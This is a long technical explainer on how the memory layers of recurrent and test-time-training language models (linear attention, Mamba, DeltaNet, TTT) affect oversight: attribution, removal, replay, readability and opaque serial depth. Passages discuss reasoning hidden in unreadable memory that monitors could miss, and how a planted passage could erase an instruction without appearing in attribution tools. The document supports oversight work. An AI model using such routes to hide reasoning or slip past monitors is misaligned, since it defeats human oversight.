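# Gradient-trained memory layers and additive memory layers: what differs for oversight

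## Layers that store the past in a matrix, and what an overseer needs to know about them

Gradient-trained memory layers and additive memory layers are parts of a language model that compress the text it has processed into a fixed-size store, usually a matrix of numbers. Both update the store with every token (a word or part of a word). An additive layer adds a term to a running sum. A gradient-trained layer takes a step of gradient descent, the procedure used to train whole neural networks, on a small learning problem inside the layer. Researchers call this test-time training (TTT) because the training continues after the model has gone into use.

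A model with TTT layers therefore keeps training part of itself during every conversation. It isn't obvious that this should worry the people who oversee the model. Oversight here means, as in the UK AI Security Institute report *Loss of Oversight* by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in operation, and investigating incidents afterwards. The question is whether writing to memory with a gradient step makes any of these harder than writing with a plain sum.

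### How a layer carries information forward

Most current language models use attention. For each token, an attention layer computes three vectors. The *key* is the address under which the layer files something, the *value* is the content it files there, and the *query* is the address it looks up. Suppose a document gives the code of a safe as 4417 and a question ten pages later asks for the code. The layer can file a value for the digits under a key for "code of the safe", and the query it computes at the question should point in roughly the direction of that key. (In a real model the directions carry no such labels.)

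Attention stores every key and value in a list called the KV cache. It compares each query with all the stored keys and returns a weighted average of the values. As the text gets longer, the list grows and the layer spends more time on each new token.

A recurrent layer keeps a *memory* of fixed size, so processing each token takes the same amount of computation however long the text becomes, but the layer has to compress the text to fit. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) measured how many associations such layers could return correctly. The number grew about linearly with the size of the memory, while rearranging the memory or adding parameters elsewhere had comparatively little effect. An overseer can find a separate entry for token 312 in a KV cache, but a recurrent memory combines all the tokens into one block of numbers, and some of them can't be recovered from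 it.

*Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024), which introduced TTT layers for language models, describes all these layers with the same three parts: an initial memory, an update rule that changes the memory when a token arrives, and a read-out rule that produces the layer's output. In the paper's comparison, slightly relabelled below, xₜ is the layer's input at token t, zₜ is its output, and A, B, C and D are fixed matrices.

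| Layer | Initial memory | Update rule | Read-out rule | Cost per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent layer | a vector s₀ | sₜ = σ(A sₜ₋₁ + B xₜ) | zₜ = C sₜ + D xₜ | constant |
| Self-attention | an empty list | append (kₜ, vₜ) | zₜ = Vₜ softmax(Kₜᵀ qₜ) | grows with t |
| Simple TTT layer | weights W₀ of a small model f | Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η∇ℓ(Wₜ₋₁; xₜ) | zₜ = f(xₜ; Wₜ) | constant |

The TTT row involves two kinds of learning. *Outer training* is the ordinary training of the whole model, and it ends before deployment. It adjusts weights such as the matrices that turn a token into a key, a value and a query, to make the model better at predicting the next token. The *inner loop* is the series of updates a layer makes to its memory while it processes text, both in training and in deployment. A 1,000-token prompt can cause 1,000 small changes to the memory.

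The *inner loss* is the quantity that the inner loop's gradient steps reduce. It usually measures how badly the memory predicts a value from its key. When the memory is a matrix S, a common choice is ‖Sk − v‖², the squared distance between the memory's output for the key k and the correct value v. The *step size*, η, scales each write.

For example, suppose S starts as all zeros and a token arrives with key (1, 0) and value (2, 4). The empty memory returns (0, 0) for that key, so the inner loss is 2² + 4² = 20. After one gradient step with η = 1/4, the memory returns (1, 2) and the loss falls to 5. With η = 1/2 it returns (2, 4) exactly and the loss is zero. With η = 1 it overshoots to (4, 8) and the loss is back at 20. In a trained network of 125 million parameters, Sun and colleagues found that a single step lowered the inner loss but never brought it to zero.

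When a memory of this sort takes the form of network weights that change during use, many papers call it *fast weights* and call the rest of the model slow weights. *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) traces the idea to work by Hinton and Plaut in 1987 and by Schmidhuber in 1992. In that paper's layers, outer training also determines the initial memory and the small predictors that set the step size. Some designs learn the inner loss in the same way. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the memory S, which changes while the model runs, from the slow parameters θ, which stay fixed.

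### Five tests

Much of the unease about TTT layers comes from the word "training". Safety evaluators normally examine a fixed snapshot of a model, as Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out, and their results hold until the developer updates it. In a TTT layer, some weights have changed by the second token, but so has a KV cache, and nobody considers that a new model. The presence of a gradient doesn't settle much either, since Sun and colleagues prove that linear attention, the simplest additive layer, is mathematically a TTT layer with particular settings.

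A more useful approach is to ask what an overseer would want to do with a memory, then check each design against the answer. No standard checklist seems to exist, so the five tests below are a working list made for this comparison.

*Attribution* means finding which tokens produced a given part of the memory or of its output. For example, an investigator who wants to know why an assistant emailed a file to a stranger needs to find the sentence that caused it to. Attribution is easier when each write depends only on its own token, because the contributions stay separate. It is harder for the update rule in the TTT row of the table, where the gradient at token t depends on Wₜ₋₁, so everything the layer processed earlier can alter what it writes now.

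*Removal* means changing the memory to what it would have been had one token never arrived. The obvious use is to undo the effect of an instruction planted in a web page. An engineer can do this by subtracting the token's write if writes are independent, but if later writes depended on it, they will still reflect its influence after the subtraction.

*Bounded change* concerns how far one input can move the memory. This affects how much a single hostile page can overwrite and how well tests on ordinary text predict behaviour on strange text. The overshoot at η = 1 above is a small example of the problem. *Test-Time Training Done Right* (2025) reports that fast weights that keep accumulating gradients suffer from exploding magnitudes or decaying memory, and addresses this by rescaling the weights to a fixed length after every update. Rescaling caps the size of the memory and therefore how far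 any one write can move it. A write can still replace most of the content, because a vector of fixed length can change direction.

*Readability* is whether anyone can decode the content. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) offers two ways to judge whether an internal state is interpretable. The first is to test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the state alone. The second is to look at what the state was trained to do, since states trained to imitate human writing tend to keep human meanings. A memory matrix fails the second test because it was trained to be useful to later layers, not to resemble text. It can do better on the first. *LOCI* (2026), a study of a video-generating model, tested whether a linear probe (a simple regression fitted to the memory's numbers)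 could recover how far the camera had turned since the first frame. Even coarse summaries of the memory gave an R² of 0.941, where 1 would be perfect recovery. But the designers had deliberately written camera geometry into the keys and values, and a memory without that encoding scored 0.646 lower in the paper's comparison. So an overseer can decode some of the content if they know what to look for and the designers have helped.

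*Reset* refers to whether the memory returns to its starting point between sequences. It does in Sun and colleagues' layers, where all sequences share the same W₀ and the later weights belong to one sequence only. But the mathematics doesn't enforce this. An operator could save the final memory from Monday's session and load it on Tuesday, and the model would then start from a state that no evaluator had examined.

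*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on models that learn in deployment, uses criteria closely related to the bounded-change and readability tests. It argues that the risks it describes are much more severe when updates are unbounded and inscrutable. The essay uses "unbounded" to mean that a system can drift arbitrarily far from the version that evaluators tested, over any number of inputs, whereas the bounded-change test concerns a single input.

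### Replay

In every design where only the memory changes, the memory is a function of the frozen weights and the input, which the operator can log. Anyone with the weights and the log can therefore start from the initial memory, feed the text through again and recover the memory as it stood at any token. They can also leave out a sentence and see what changes. This is called *replay*, and it works even when the update rule includes a gradient step, because that step is a calculation that can be repeated.

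Researchers already replay recorded inputs to study such layers. *LOCI* fed the same recorded video history through two models and compared where each attended at 154 moments when the camera returned to a place it had already shown. For deployed systems, Taylor, summarising the AI Security Institute's report, recommends that developers keep logs sufficient to reproduce and investigate concerning behaviour. For a memory layer, such a log needs little beyond the text itself, but it must include the tokens the model generated, the exact version of the weights and how the software grouped the tokens.

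Sun and colleagues process tokens in batches of 16 and compute every gradient in a batch from the memory as it stood when the previous batch ended. An investigator who deletes a token can easily overlook this grouping. Each later token moves up a place and some land in a different batch, so the memory changes for reasons unrelated to the deleted content. Replacing the token with a blank that has a step size of zero would avoid this. Rounding is also a problem, because hardware that adds numbers in a varying order may not reproduce a long chain of updates to the last digit.

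A single replay takes about as much compute as the original pass over the text. To remove one token, the investigator can start from a copy of the memory saved just before it, but must then rerun the rest of the text through the whole model, because a change in one layer's output alters the input of the layers above it. Attributing a behaviour by deleting each token of a 100,000-token document in turn, and rerunning what follows, takes about 50,000 times the compute of the original pass. Splitting the document into 500 passages and deleting those one at a time reduces this to about 250 times, which is feasible for a serious incident but not for routine monitoring. Deletion can also mislead, because if two passages are each enough to trigger a behaviour, the behaviour will persist when only one of them is removed.

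Replay reproduces the matrix but does not make its content any easier to interpret. *HiPPO Zoo* (2026), a paper on making memory explicit in a related family of recurrent layers, describes the internal states of such networks as generally "opaque summaries of history". An auditor can use replay to establish that an answer would have been different without page 40, but not to learn what the memory holds about a user or how it will affect the reply to a question that nobody has asked yet. The auditor can copy the memory and try many questions on it, but this is behavioural testing and has the usual gaps.

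### What others have written about overseeing such memory

No published experiment appears to have compared additive and gradient-trained layers for ease of oversight, so most judgements on the five tests have to come from the mathematics. *Loss of Oversight* counts memory architectures among its five sources of oversight signal, but Taylor's summary mainly covers systems that store memories as vectors instead of text, or that keep updating their weights between sessions. These systems fail on reset and readability, which can happen with or without a gradient step.

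The most direct treatment concerns hidden reasoning. Many current models reason in written text before they answer, and overseers can read that text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define *opaque serial depth* as the length of the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable step such as a written token. In a standard attention model with L layers, vectors of width D and T tokens, this depth grows as L(log T + log D). With recurrent layers, their bound becomes (L + T) log D, which grows linearly with the length of the text. If a model can read from and write to an uninterpretable memory that persists across separate queries, the depth is unbounded by this definition.

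Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) apply a refined version of this measure to particular designs in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a paper from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They rate Mamba and DeltaNet, two recurrent designs, as a moderate increase over standard attention. Both normally run token by token, but an equivalent computation can produce each output from the preceding tokens in far fewer sequential steps. They rate test-time training as a substantial increase, mainly because updating weights during use could carry information from a model's last layer back to its first, where the next token's computation can build on it. This could allow long chains of reasoning that never appear as text. They are most worried about schemes in which outer training optimises the model to make its inner updates more useful, because that gives the model a direct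 incentive to record unreadable intermediate results in its weights. They also write that there is "room for debate" about the classification, and consider test-time training generally much less concerning than designs that replace written reasoning entirely with hidden vectors.

Their ratings do not separate additive memories from gradient-trained ones. DeltaNet's write is a gradient step on a simple inner loss, yet it is rated moderate because its updates have a shallow equivalent. The argument about the last layer and the first also fits some TTT designs better than others. In Sun and colleagues' layers, each memory sits inside one layer and learns only from that layer's input, so information can pass to higher layers and later tokens but can return to lower layers only through the written text. This is the recurrent pattern in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' analysis, and its depth can still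 grow with every token. Replay does not help here, because it runs through the same unreadable steps.

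## Linear attention: a memory that is a sum

Linear attention differs from ordinary attention by one change to the formula. In ordinary attention, the weights in the average of the values come from the exponential function. Leaving out a scaling constant, the output for token t is

oₜ = Σⱼ exp(qₜ·kⱼ) vⱼ / Σⱼ exp(qₜ·kⱼ)

where the sums run over all tokens j up to t. This weighting is the softmax. Because the exponential takes the query and the key together, the layer can't process a key fully until it has the query, which is why it needs the KV cache.

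Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, replaced the exponential with a product φ(q)·φ(k), in which a function φ acts on the query and the key separately. The query then becomes a common factor and moves outside the sum:

Σⱼ (φ(qₜ)·φ(kⱼ)) vⱼ = (Σⱼ vⱼ φ(kⱼ)ᵀ) φ(qₜ)

The bracket on the right doesn't contain the query, so the layer can build up the bracket as tokens arrive and discard each key and value after use. No finite φ reproduces the exponential exactly, so this layer computes something different from ordinary attention. Katharopoulos and colleagues chose a φ that keeps all the weights positive. They reported performance similar to that of ordinary transformers, with generation up to 4,000 times faster on very long sequences.

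Their version also keeps a running sum of the keys to serve as the denominator. Many later designs drop it. *ReGLA* (2025) notes that the denominator requires the layer to accumulate positive values, which may cause instability on long inputs, and that some researchers found no loss of performance without it. With φ gone as well, the layer has the form that *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) gives:

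Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ, oₜ = Sₜqₜ, S₀ = 0

The term vkᵀ is the matrix made by multiplying every entry of v by every entry of k. For example, the key (1, 0) and the value (2, 4) give a matrix with rows (2, 0) and (4, 0). Multiplying this matrix by the query (1, 0) returns the value (2, 4).

### What an overseer gains inside one layer

Suppose keys and values are single numbers, so the memory is too. Token A has key 1 and value 1, and the next token, B, has key 1 and value 3. A's write is 1 × 1 = 1 and B's is 3 × 1 = 3, so the memory holds 1 + 3 = 4.

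B's write would have been 3 whatever the memory held before, and the memory would still hold 4 if B had come first. An engineer can remove A by subtracting its write, which leaves 3, the same value the memory would hold if the layer had only received B.

Attribution is just as simple. *Alleviating Forgetfulness of Linear Attention by Hybrid Sparse Attention* (2025) writes the layer's output as Σⱼ (qₜ·kⱼ) vⱼ, with one term per token. For the query 1, A contributes 1 and B contributes 3, which add up to the output of 4. The same holds for whole passages. *Learning without training* (2025) shows that deleting a chunk of context from a linear attention layer removes one matrix, the sum of that chunk's vkᵀ terms, which is the same for every later query.

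Adding the denominator back makes little difference. The memory is 4 and the key sum is 2, so the layer returns the average, 4/2 = 2. To remove A, we now subtract A's contribution from both totals, which gives 3/1 = 3.

But the terms can't be recovered from the matrix alone. A memory of 4 could have come from 1 and 3 or from 2 and 2. The layer discards the individual keys and values, so an investigator must either have logged them or recover them by replay. A single replay is enough to list every token's contribution to every output of that layer, whereas the deletion method needs a new run for each token it tests. One replay is enough because the writes don't depend on the memory.

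### Meaning, overlap and growth

An overseer who knows which matrix token 312 added to the memory can't infer its meaning from that alone, because the directions of keys and values have no labels. Outer training doesn't determine these directions uniquely. If an engineer applied the same rotation to every key and query in a layer, each product q·k and every output would stay the same, but the numbers in the memory would change. An overseer can interpret the memory only together with the weights that write to it and read from it.

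Overlapping keys cause a different problem. Suppose A has key (1, 0) and value 1, while B has key (0.6, 0.8) and value 3. A query of (1, 0) should return A's value, but it returns 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.8. The split into terms is still exact, but most of the output comes from B. At most d keys can be mutually perpendicular in d dimensions, so some overlap is unavoidable in a long text. *The Query Knows What to Forget* (2026) describes each read as one target term plus interference from every other stored key that overlaps the query, and this interference grows with context length.

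Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, worked out how much room a memory needs despite this blurring. They reduced Mamba to a plain sum by removing its gates and nonlinear parts. When the number of facts F is large compared with the dimensions N and D of the memory, the probability of recalling one correctly is approximately

Φ(√(ND/F) − √(2 log V))

where V is the size of the vocabulary and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Twice as many facts need twice as large a memory, while a larger vocabulary costs much less. Trained models followed the predicted curve closely. Full Mamba layers followed it too once the researchers had adjusted a constant by hand, which is good evidence but not a proof that the full layers work the same way.

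The sum can also grow without limit as writes add up over many inputs. A single write has size ‖v‖‖k‖ regardless of what is already in the memory, so a plain sum still does well on the bounded-change test for one input. *Variational Linear Attention* (2026) measured a memory of size about 1,600 after 1,000 tokens of standard linear attention, while the memory in its own self-limiting design stayed below 15.

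The memory's direction can also change with context length. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) studied models that process the rows of a table as context and were trained on 1,000 rows. The further the context length was from 1,000 rows, the more the memory's direction differed from its direction at that length, especially in the deeper layers. This is a problem for anyone who tests a model on short texts, because the memory it builds from a long text may be unlike any seen in the tests.

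### Decay and gates

Most current designs shrink the old memory before each write. In Gated Linear Attention, as *Kaczmarz Linear Attention* (2026) describes it, each token supplies a set of multipliers between 0 and 1, called a gate, that determines how much of the existing content is kept. Mamba layers do something similar. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* notes that changing the memory between steps in this way lets a model erase old content and stops the linear growth, but biases the model towards recent text.

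*HorizonStream* (2026), a paper on reconstructing 3D scenes from video, proves that if no gate exceeds some γ below 1, the combined contribution of the writes can never be larger than the largest possible single write divided by 1 − γ. For γ = 0.99, the limit is 100 times the largest possible single write, however long the input.

The write still doesn't depend on the memory, so the output still splits into one term per token. *Sequential Token Merging* (2025) gives the expansion for Mamba, in which each token's write appears in the final memory multiplied by all the later gates. With a constant gate of 0.99, a write keeps about 37% of its strength after 100 tokens and 0.004% after 1,000. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) used this kind of expansion to build attention-style maps for Mamba layers, and adapted a transformer attribution method to work on them.

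Order now matters. If A writes 1, B writes 3, and each halves the memory before writing, A followed by B gives ½ × 1 + 3 = 3.5, and B followed by A gives ½ × 3 + 1 = 2.5. Removal also takes more care. In the first case, an engineer can remove A by subtracting the 0.5 that remains of its write, which leaves 3. Subtracting 3 to remove B leaves 0.5, but the memory would hold 1 without B, because B's gate halved A's write. The engineer has to undo B's gate as well as its write. If that gate was zero, A's content is gone from the memory and only a log or a replay can restore it.

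### Why subtraction fails across layers

All of this assumes that removing a token leaves the other tokens' keys and values unchanged. That is true in the lowest layer if each key and value there depends only on its own token, but it is not true in higher layers.

The earlier plain sum shows why if we add an upper layer that writes the lower layer's outputs as its values, always with key 1. When A arrives, the lower layer returns 1. When B arrives, it returns 4, because its memory now includes A. The upper memory then holds 1 + 4 = 5, and subtracting A's own write leaves 4. But in a replay without A, the lower layer returns 3 for B, so the upper memory holds 3. The difference of 1 is A's influence on the lower layer's output for B, which entered the upper memory as part of B's write.

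The same is true of an ordinary transformer. Deleting a token's entries from the KV cache leaves its influence in the entries that later tokens made in higher layers. Combining memories to save computation runs into the same limit. *PICASO* (2025) merges the memories of documents that a model has processed separately, and averages over different orders because decay makes the result depend on which document came last. *Priming* (2026) notes that such merging, before any averaging, is exact for a single Mamba-2 layer.

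Ramesh (2026), in *Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention*, tested removing records from memory in whole models from the Qwen and Kimi families. These models use the delta rule, which writes the difference between the new value and what the memory already returns. Ramesh saved the change that a record made to the memory, carried this change forward through the later updates, and used it to correct the final memory. The corrected memory differed from the one built from the same conversation without the record, by more than rounding error could explain. Replay from a saved checkpoint did match that memory in all 80 contexts.

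This result is mainly evidence about stacking layers, even though the delta rule's writes depend on the memory. If the later keys, values and gates had stayed the same, the update equations would have carried the saved change forward exactly. The mismatch must therefore come from later tokens whose keys, values or gates were different without the record, as B's value was in the two-layer example. A stack of purely additive layers should fail in the same way.

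Exact attribution is difficult here too, because several quantities change at once. Suppose deleting some text elsewhere lowers a key from 2 to 1 and a value from 3 to 1. Their product falls from 6 to 1, a drop of 5. Starting from the lower pair, raising only the key adds 1 and raising only the value adds 2. The remaining 2 appears only when both change. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) splits such shared amounts equally. It runs the model once on the original prompt and once with the chosen tokens masked, then works backwards through every operation to give each token a positive or negative share of the change in the response's log-probability. The shares add up to the measured change.

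DeltaTrace needs only two forward runs and one backward pass, far less computation than deleting tokens one by one. Liang and colleagues compared it with an earlier method, FlashTrace, on Qwen3.5-9B, a model that mixes attention with recurrent layers. They used two scores that check a ranking of tokens by deleting them. DeltaTrace did better on 9 of 13 tasks by one score and on 12 by the other. Still, the equal split is a convention, and a different rule would give different shares with the same total. The terms inside a single linear attention layer involve no such choice.

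### Reading the memory in practice

Several studies have tried to read these memories directly. In Koren and colleagues' simplified Mamba, the memory looked like random numbers, but multiplying it by matrices built from the model's weights revealed a table with a mark for each pair of words in the context. The model had compressed the table in a way that its weights could reverse. A memory can hardly be more readable than this, but the model had only one layer and performed an artificial symbol-matching task.

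In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) froze pretrained Mamba models of 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters and trained a second copy of each to reconstruct ordinary text from the frozen model's memory. For the smallest model, the overlap between the input and the reconstruction, scored out of 100, fell from 98.6 on 4-token texts to 85.0 at 128 tokens and 66.6 at 256. The reconstructions were worst for numbers. In 256-token stretches of news, they omitted 50.8% of the numbers for the smallest model and 22.7% for the largest. An investigator who tries to recover the code of a safe this way is therefore likely to get it wrong.

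A failed reconstruction doesn't prove that the information is gone, since the decoder may not have learned to extract it. A fluent reconstruction may include details that weren't in the memory, because a language model can fill gaps with plausible guesses. In one of the paper's examples, "42" was reconstructed as "57".

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, instead examined which words the memory makes the model more likely to produce. They measured how small changes to the memory affect the model's final layer, averaged this over 1,000 prompts, and used the result to convert a memory into a ranking of vocabulary words. The method requires no labelled examples of what to look for. They also applied it to the residual stream, the vector that passes from layer to layer for the current token, and tested both versions on prompts with a known intermediate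 step.

On the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2, reading the memory worked better than reading the residual stream on all six kinds of task. On a scale from 0 to 1, reading the memory scored 0.795 for the order of arithmetic operations, against 0.460 for the residual stream, and 0.101 for poetry, against 0.029. One prompt asked about the northern border of the state that contains the Space Needle, without mentioning Seattle. Seattle still ranked first in one layer's memory from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. For part of that stretch, it was outside the top 100 in the residual stream at every layer, so a monitor that checked only the residual stream would have missed it there.

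The memory readout can also fail to show an expected word. When asked about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, the model correctly answered 5, although "May" never entered the top 100 in the memory. After a list of 80 words, only about seven earlier words ranked in the top five at any layer of Mamba-1 or Mamba-2. A word's absence from the readout is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using it. The test covered only single-token words.

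Wang and Reid also edited what they had found. By changing the memory and the residual stream together, they put a chosen word among Mamba-2's top five predictions in 333 of 335 trials. Getting a model to reason with a new concept was much harder. When they replaced one concept with another in a two-step question, the models often produced the new concept itself instead of the answer that followed from it. Editing only the memory of a Mamba-3 model gave the correct new answer in 16 of 90 trials, and editing the residual stream as well reduced this to zero.

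A memory can also contain what the model is about to look up. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, tested hybrid models, which combine recurrent layers with a few attention layers. They gave the models a list of eight word pairs, such as "mango=wood", and a question about one of them. In Qwen3.5-9B, they copied the memories of three neighbouring recurrent layers from a prompt with a question about one word into a second prompt with a question about another. In 99% of cases the model answered the first prompt's question, although the text of the second prompt had not changed.

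Simpler tests would have missed this. Copying the output of any one of the three layers changed no answers, and switching off all three left accuracy at 100% because later layers compensated. In a larger Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, redirecting the answer required copying the outputs of several groups of layers together. An overseer who inspects one layer at a time, or judges a layer's importance by removing it, could wrongly conclude that these layers don't matter.

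The same study offers a rare direct comparison between two kinds of memory. Qwen3.5's recurrent layers use the delta rule, while those in IBM's Granite 4.0 use Mamba-2's decaying sum. Zeng and colleagues replaced the recurrent layers that direct lookup in the 7-billion-parameter Granite model with layers from Qwen3.5-9B, connecting them through fitted linear maps and retraining neither model. Accuracy was 94%, compared with zero when the layers were missing. The reverse swap, tested on a shortened Qwen model, reached only 46%, compared with 35% when the layers were missing and 75% when they were intact. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the reverse swap did worse because Granite spreads the work of directing lookup over two groups of layers with an attention layer between them. If so, the weaker result is due to how Granite arranges its layers, not how they write to memory.

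## DeltaNet and MesaNet: one gradient step and the exact solution

The recurrent layers in Qwen3.5 use the delta rule, which writes only the difference between a new value and what the memory already returns for its key. Widrow and Hoff introduced the rule in 1960 to train simple networks. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) applied it to linear attention, and later papers call the resulting layer DeltaNet.

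Schlag and colleagues wanted a memory that could change its contents. If a document gives the code of a safe as 4417 and later corrects it to 9020, a memory that only adds entries can't replace the old code. It stores both codes under the same key and returns a mixture of the two.

The delta rule follows from the squared-error inner loss, with a factor of ½ that simplifies the gradient:

ℓ(S) = ½‖Sk − v‖²

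The gradient of this loss with respect to S is (Sk − v)kᵀ. One step of size η against the gradient gives

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ − η(Sₜ₋₁k − v)kᵀ = Sₜ₋₁(I − ηkkᵀ) + ηvkᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. (Without the ½ the gradient doubles, so the step of 1/4 in the first worked example does the same as a step of 1/2 here.)

The middle expression describes the update as a correction, in which the layer computes its error and writes a fraction η of it back at the address k. The expression on the right describes the same update as an erasure followed by a write. Multiplying by I − ηkkᵀ shrinks what the memory holds along k and leaves perpendicular directions unchanged, and adding ηvkᵀ then writes the new value.

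Linear attention is also a gradient step, but on a different loss. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) derives it from the loss −v·(Sk), which falls as the memory's output for k points more strongly towards v. The gradient of that loss is −vkᵀ, which doesn't contain S, so the write can't depend on what the memory holds. DeltaNet uses the squared error, whose gradient does contain S. As *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) points out, DeltaNet therefore takes the previous fast weights into account when it generates the next update, unlike linear Transformers. A review, *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025), groups both with Mamba-2 and several other designs in a family whose members differ only in their update rules.

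### What a token wrote and what it changed

As in the plain-sum example, token A has key 1 and value 1, and token B has key 1 and value 3. The memory starts at zero, and η = 0.5. If A comes first, it writes 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5. The memory then returns 0.5 for B's key, so B writes 0.5 × (3 − 0.5) = 1.25 and the memory ends at 1.75. If B comes first, it writes 0.5 × (3 − 0) = 1.5, then A writes 0.5 × (1 − 1.5) = −0.25, and the memory ends at 1.25.

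If an engineer logs A's write and later subtracts it from 1.75, the result is 1.25. But if A had never arrived, B would have written 1.5, which the memory would now hold. The subtraction removes too much because B had already erased half of what A wrote.

Attribution survives this, thanks to the erase-and-write form of the update. In that form B multiplies the memory by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which leaves 0.25 of A's value, and then adds 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The two parts add up to 1.75, and subtracting 0.25 gives the correct answer for a memory without A. There are now three different numbers that someone might call a token's contribution:

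| | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the layer wrote when the token arrived | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| What remains of the token's value at the end | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| How much lower the memory would be without the token | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 |

For the plain sum, all three rows would be 1, 3 and 4. Under the delta rule, the bottom row falls short of 1.75 because B added 1.5 of its own and erased 0.25 of A's.

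The middle row generalises to any number of tokens. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, expand the delta rule over a sequence to make it faster to train. Starting from an empty memory, their expansion becomes

S_T = Σᵢ ηᵢvᵢkᵢᵀ (I − ηᵢ₊₁kᵢ₊₁kᵢ₊₁ᵀ) ⋯ (I − η_T k_T k_Tᵀ)

Each token contributes one term to DeltaNet's memory: its value, written at its key and then shrunk by every later key. The shrink factors contain only keys and step sizes, so an investigator can compute them from a log or a single replay. One backward pass through the keys then gives every token's share of the layer's output for a given query. Yang and colleagues don't discuss oversight, but exact attribution inside one layer follows directly from their equation. DeltaNet can also be described as a decaying sum whose gate is a matrix computed from the key, so the distinction between "additive" and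 "gradient-trained" depends partly on how the update is written.

A general method also covers the bottom row. When the same token updates two memories, the difference between them is multiplied by I − ηkkᵀ and doesn't otherwise change. An engineer can therefore remove a token by multiplying its write by this factor for each later token, then subtracting the result from the memory. This works even if B erased A completely, because B's logged write records the difference between the two values. Ramesh tried this correction in the Qwen and Kimi models, where it failed because the layers are stacked.

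An attribution tool that only lists the values that reached an output can miss a token that erases memory. For example, a third token, C, with key 1 and value 0 would add nothing but would halve the memory. The tool would give C a share of zero, although the memory would be twice as large without it. In principle, a planted passage could weaken an earlier instruction this way without appearing on the list. In a plain sum, a passage can only cancel an instruction by writing an opposite value, which would appear as a separate term. No published attack on a real model seems to use this method, and a tool that computes the bottom row would detect it. A gate can also erase content without appearing on the list, but a scalar gate shrinks everything in the memory together, whereas the delta rule can erase one address and leave the rest.

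### How large a step can be

After an update, the memory's error for the same key is

Sₜk − v = (1 − η‖k‖²)(Sₜ₋₁k − v)

Each update multiplies the error by 1 − η‖k‖², so its effect depends on the product η‖k‖². If the product is between 0 and 1, the error shrinks. At exactly 1, the memory returns the new value exactly and the old entry for that key is gone. Between 1 and 2, the update overshoots but still reduces the error. Above 2, each repetition makes the error larger. For example, with a key of length 10 and η = 0.5, the factor is 1 − 50 = −49, and three repetitions of one token would multiply the size of the error by more than 100,000.

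Designers prevent this by limiting both quantities. In the layer by Schlag and colleagues, each token's step size passes through a function that keeps it between 0 and 1, and the layer rescales its keys so that their components are positive and sum to 1, which means no key is longer than 1. *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (2022) calls normalisation crucial for stability under the delta rule. Schlag and colleagues also note that although η depends only on the layer's current input, that input carries information about the whole context in every layer except the lowest. An earlier paragraph can thus influence how strongly a later sentence gets written. (Some newer designs go further and let the memory set its own step sizes.)

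Yang and colleagues mention that researchers sometimes let η reach 2, because a negative factor lets the memory track changing states. A token with key 1, value 0 and η = 2 flips the sign of the memory each time it appears, like a light switch being toggled. With keys of length 1, the memory is stable only up to η = 2, so this range leaves no margin.

The same arithmetic explains why the delta rule can keep a memory small. If token B appears 1,000 times, a plain sum reaches 3,000. DeltaNet with η = 0.5 reaches 2.997 after ten appearances and never passes 3, because each update adds only half of the remaining error.

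The guarantee is weaker when keys vary. With keys of length 1 and steps no larger than 1, the size of the memory after t tokens is at most √t times the length of the longest value, whereas a plain sum can reach t times that length. After 10,000 tokens, these limits are 100 and 10,000 times that length. A sequence can reach the lower limit with steps of size 1 if each new key points in a direction for which the memory currently returns zero. Ordinary text seems unlikely to do this, but guaranteeing a fixed bound on the memory requires an additional mechanism, such as decay.

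The bounded-change test gives a mixed result for single inputs. Unlike in a plain sum, the size of a write depends on the memory as well as the input, so a value that contradicts a large existing entry causes a large write. One token with η = 1 and a matching key can replace an entry that a hundred earlier tokens had all reinforced. The designers wanted this behavior for cases like the corrected safe code, but it would also be useful to an attacker.

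Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Longhorn*, remove the risk of overshoot by changing the problem. Rather than step along a gradient, their layer picks the new memory that minimises

‖S − Sₜ₋₁‖² + β‖Sk − v‖²

The first part keeps the memory close to what it was, the second fits the new pair, and β sets the balance. The solution is again a delta rule, with a step size of β/(1 + β‖k‖²). The step size times ‖k‖² is below 1 for every positive β and every key. With β = 1, the step is 0.5 for k = 1, as in the two-token example. For the problematic key of length 10 above, it drops to 1/101, and the error shrinks by 99%.

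Liu and colleagues built a slightly different version of Longhorn, keeping only the diagonal of the matrix kkᵀ because the full matrix was too awkward for parallel training. Each column of the memory now fades by its own factor and the columns no longer mix, so the layer is again a decaying sum, with a gate computed from the key. A 1.3-billion-parameter version matched Mamba's quality with about 1.8 times less training data, and handled texts up to 16 times longer than those in its training. On the five tests, it belongs with the gated layers of the previous section, although its derivation starts from an optimisation problem.

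### Adding decay to the delta rule

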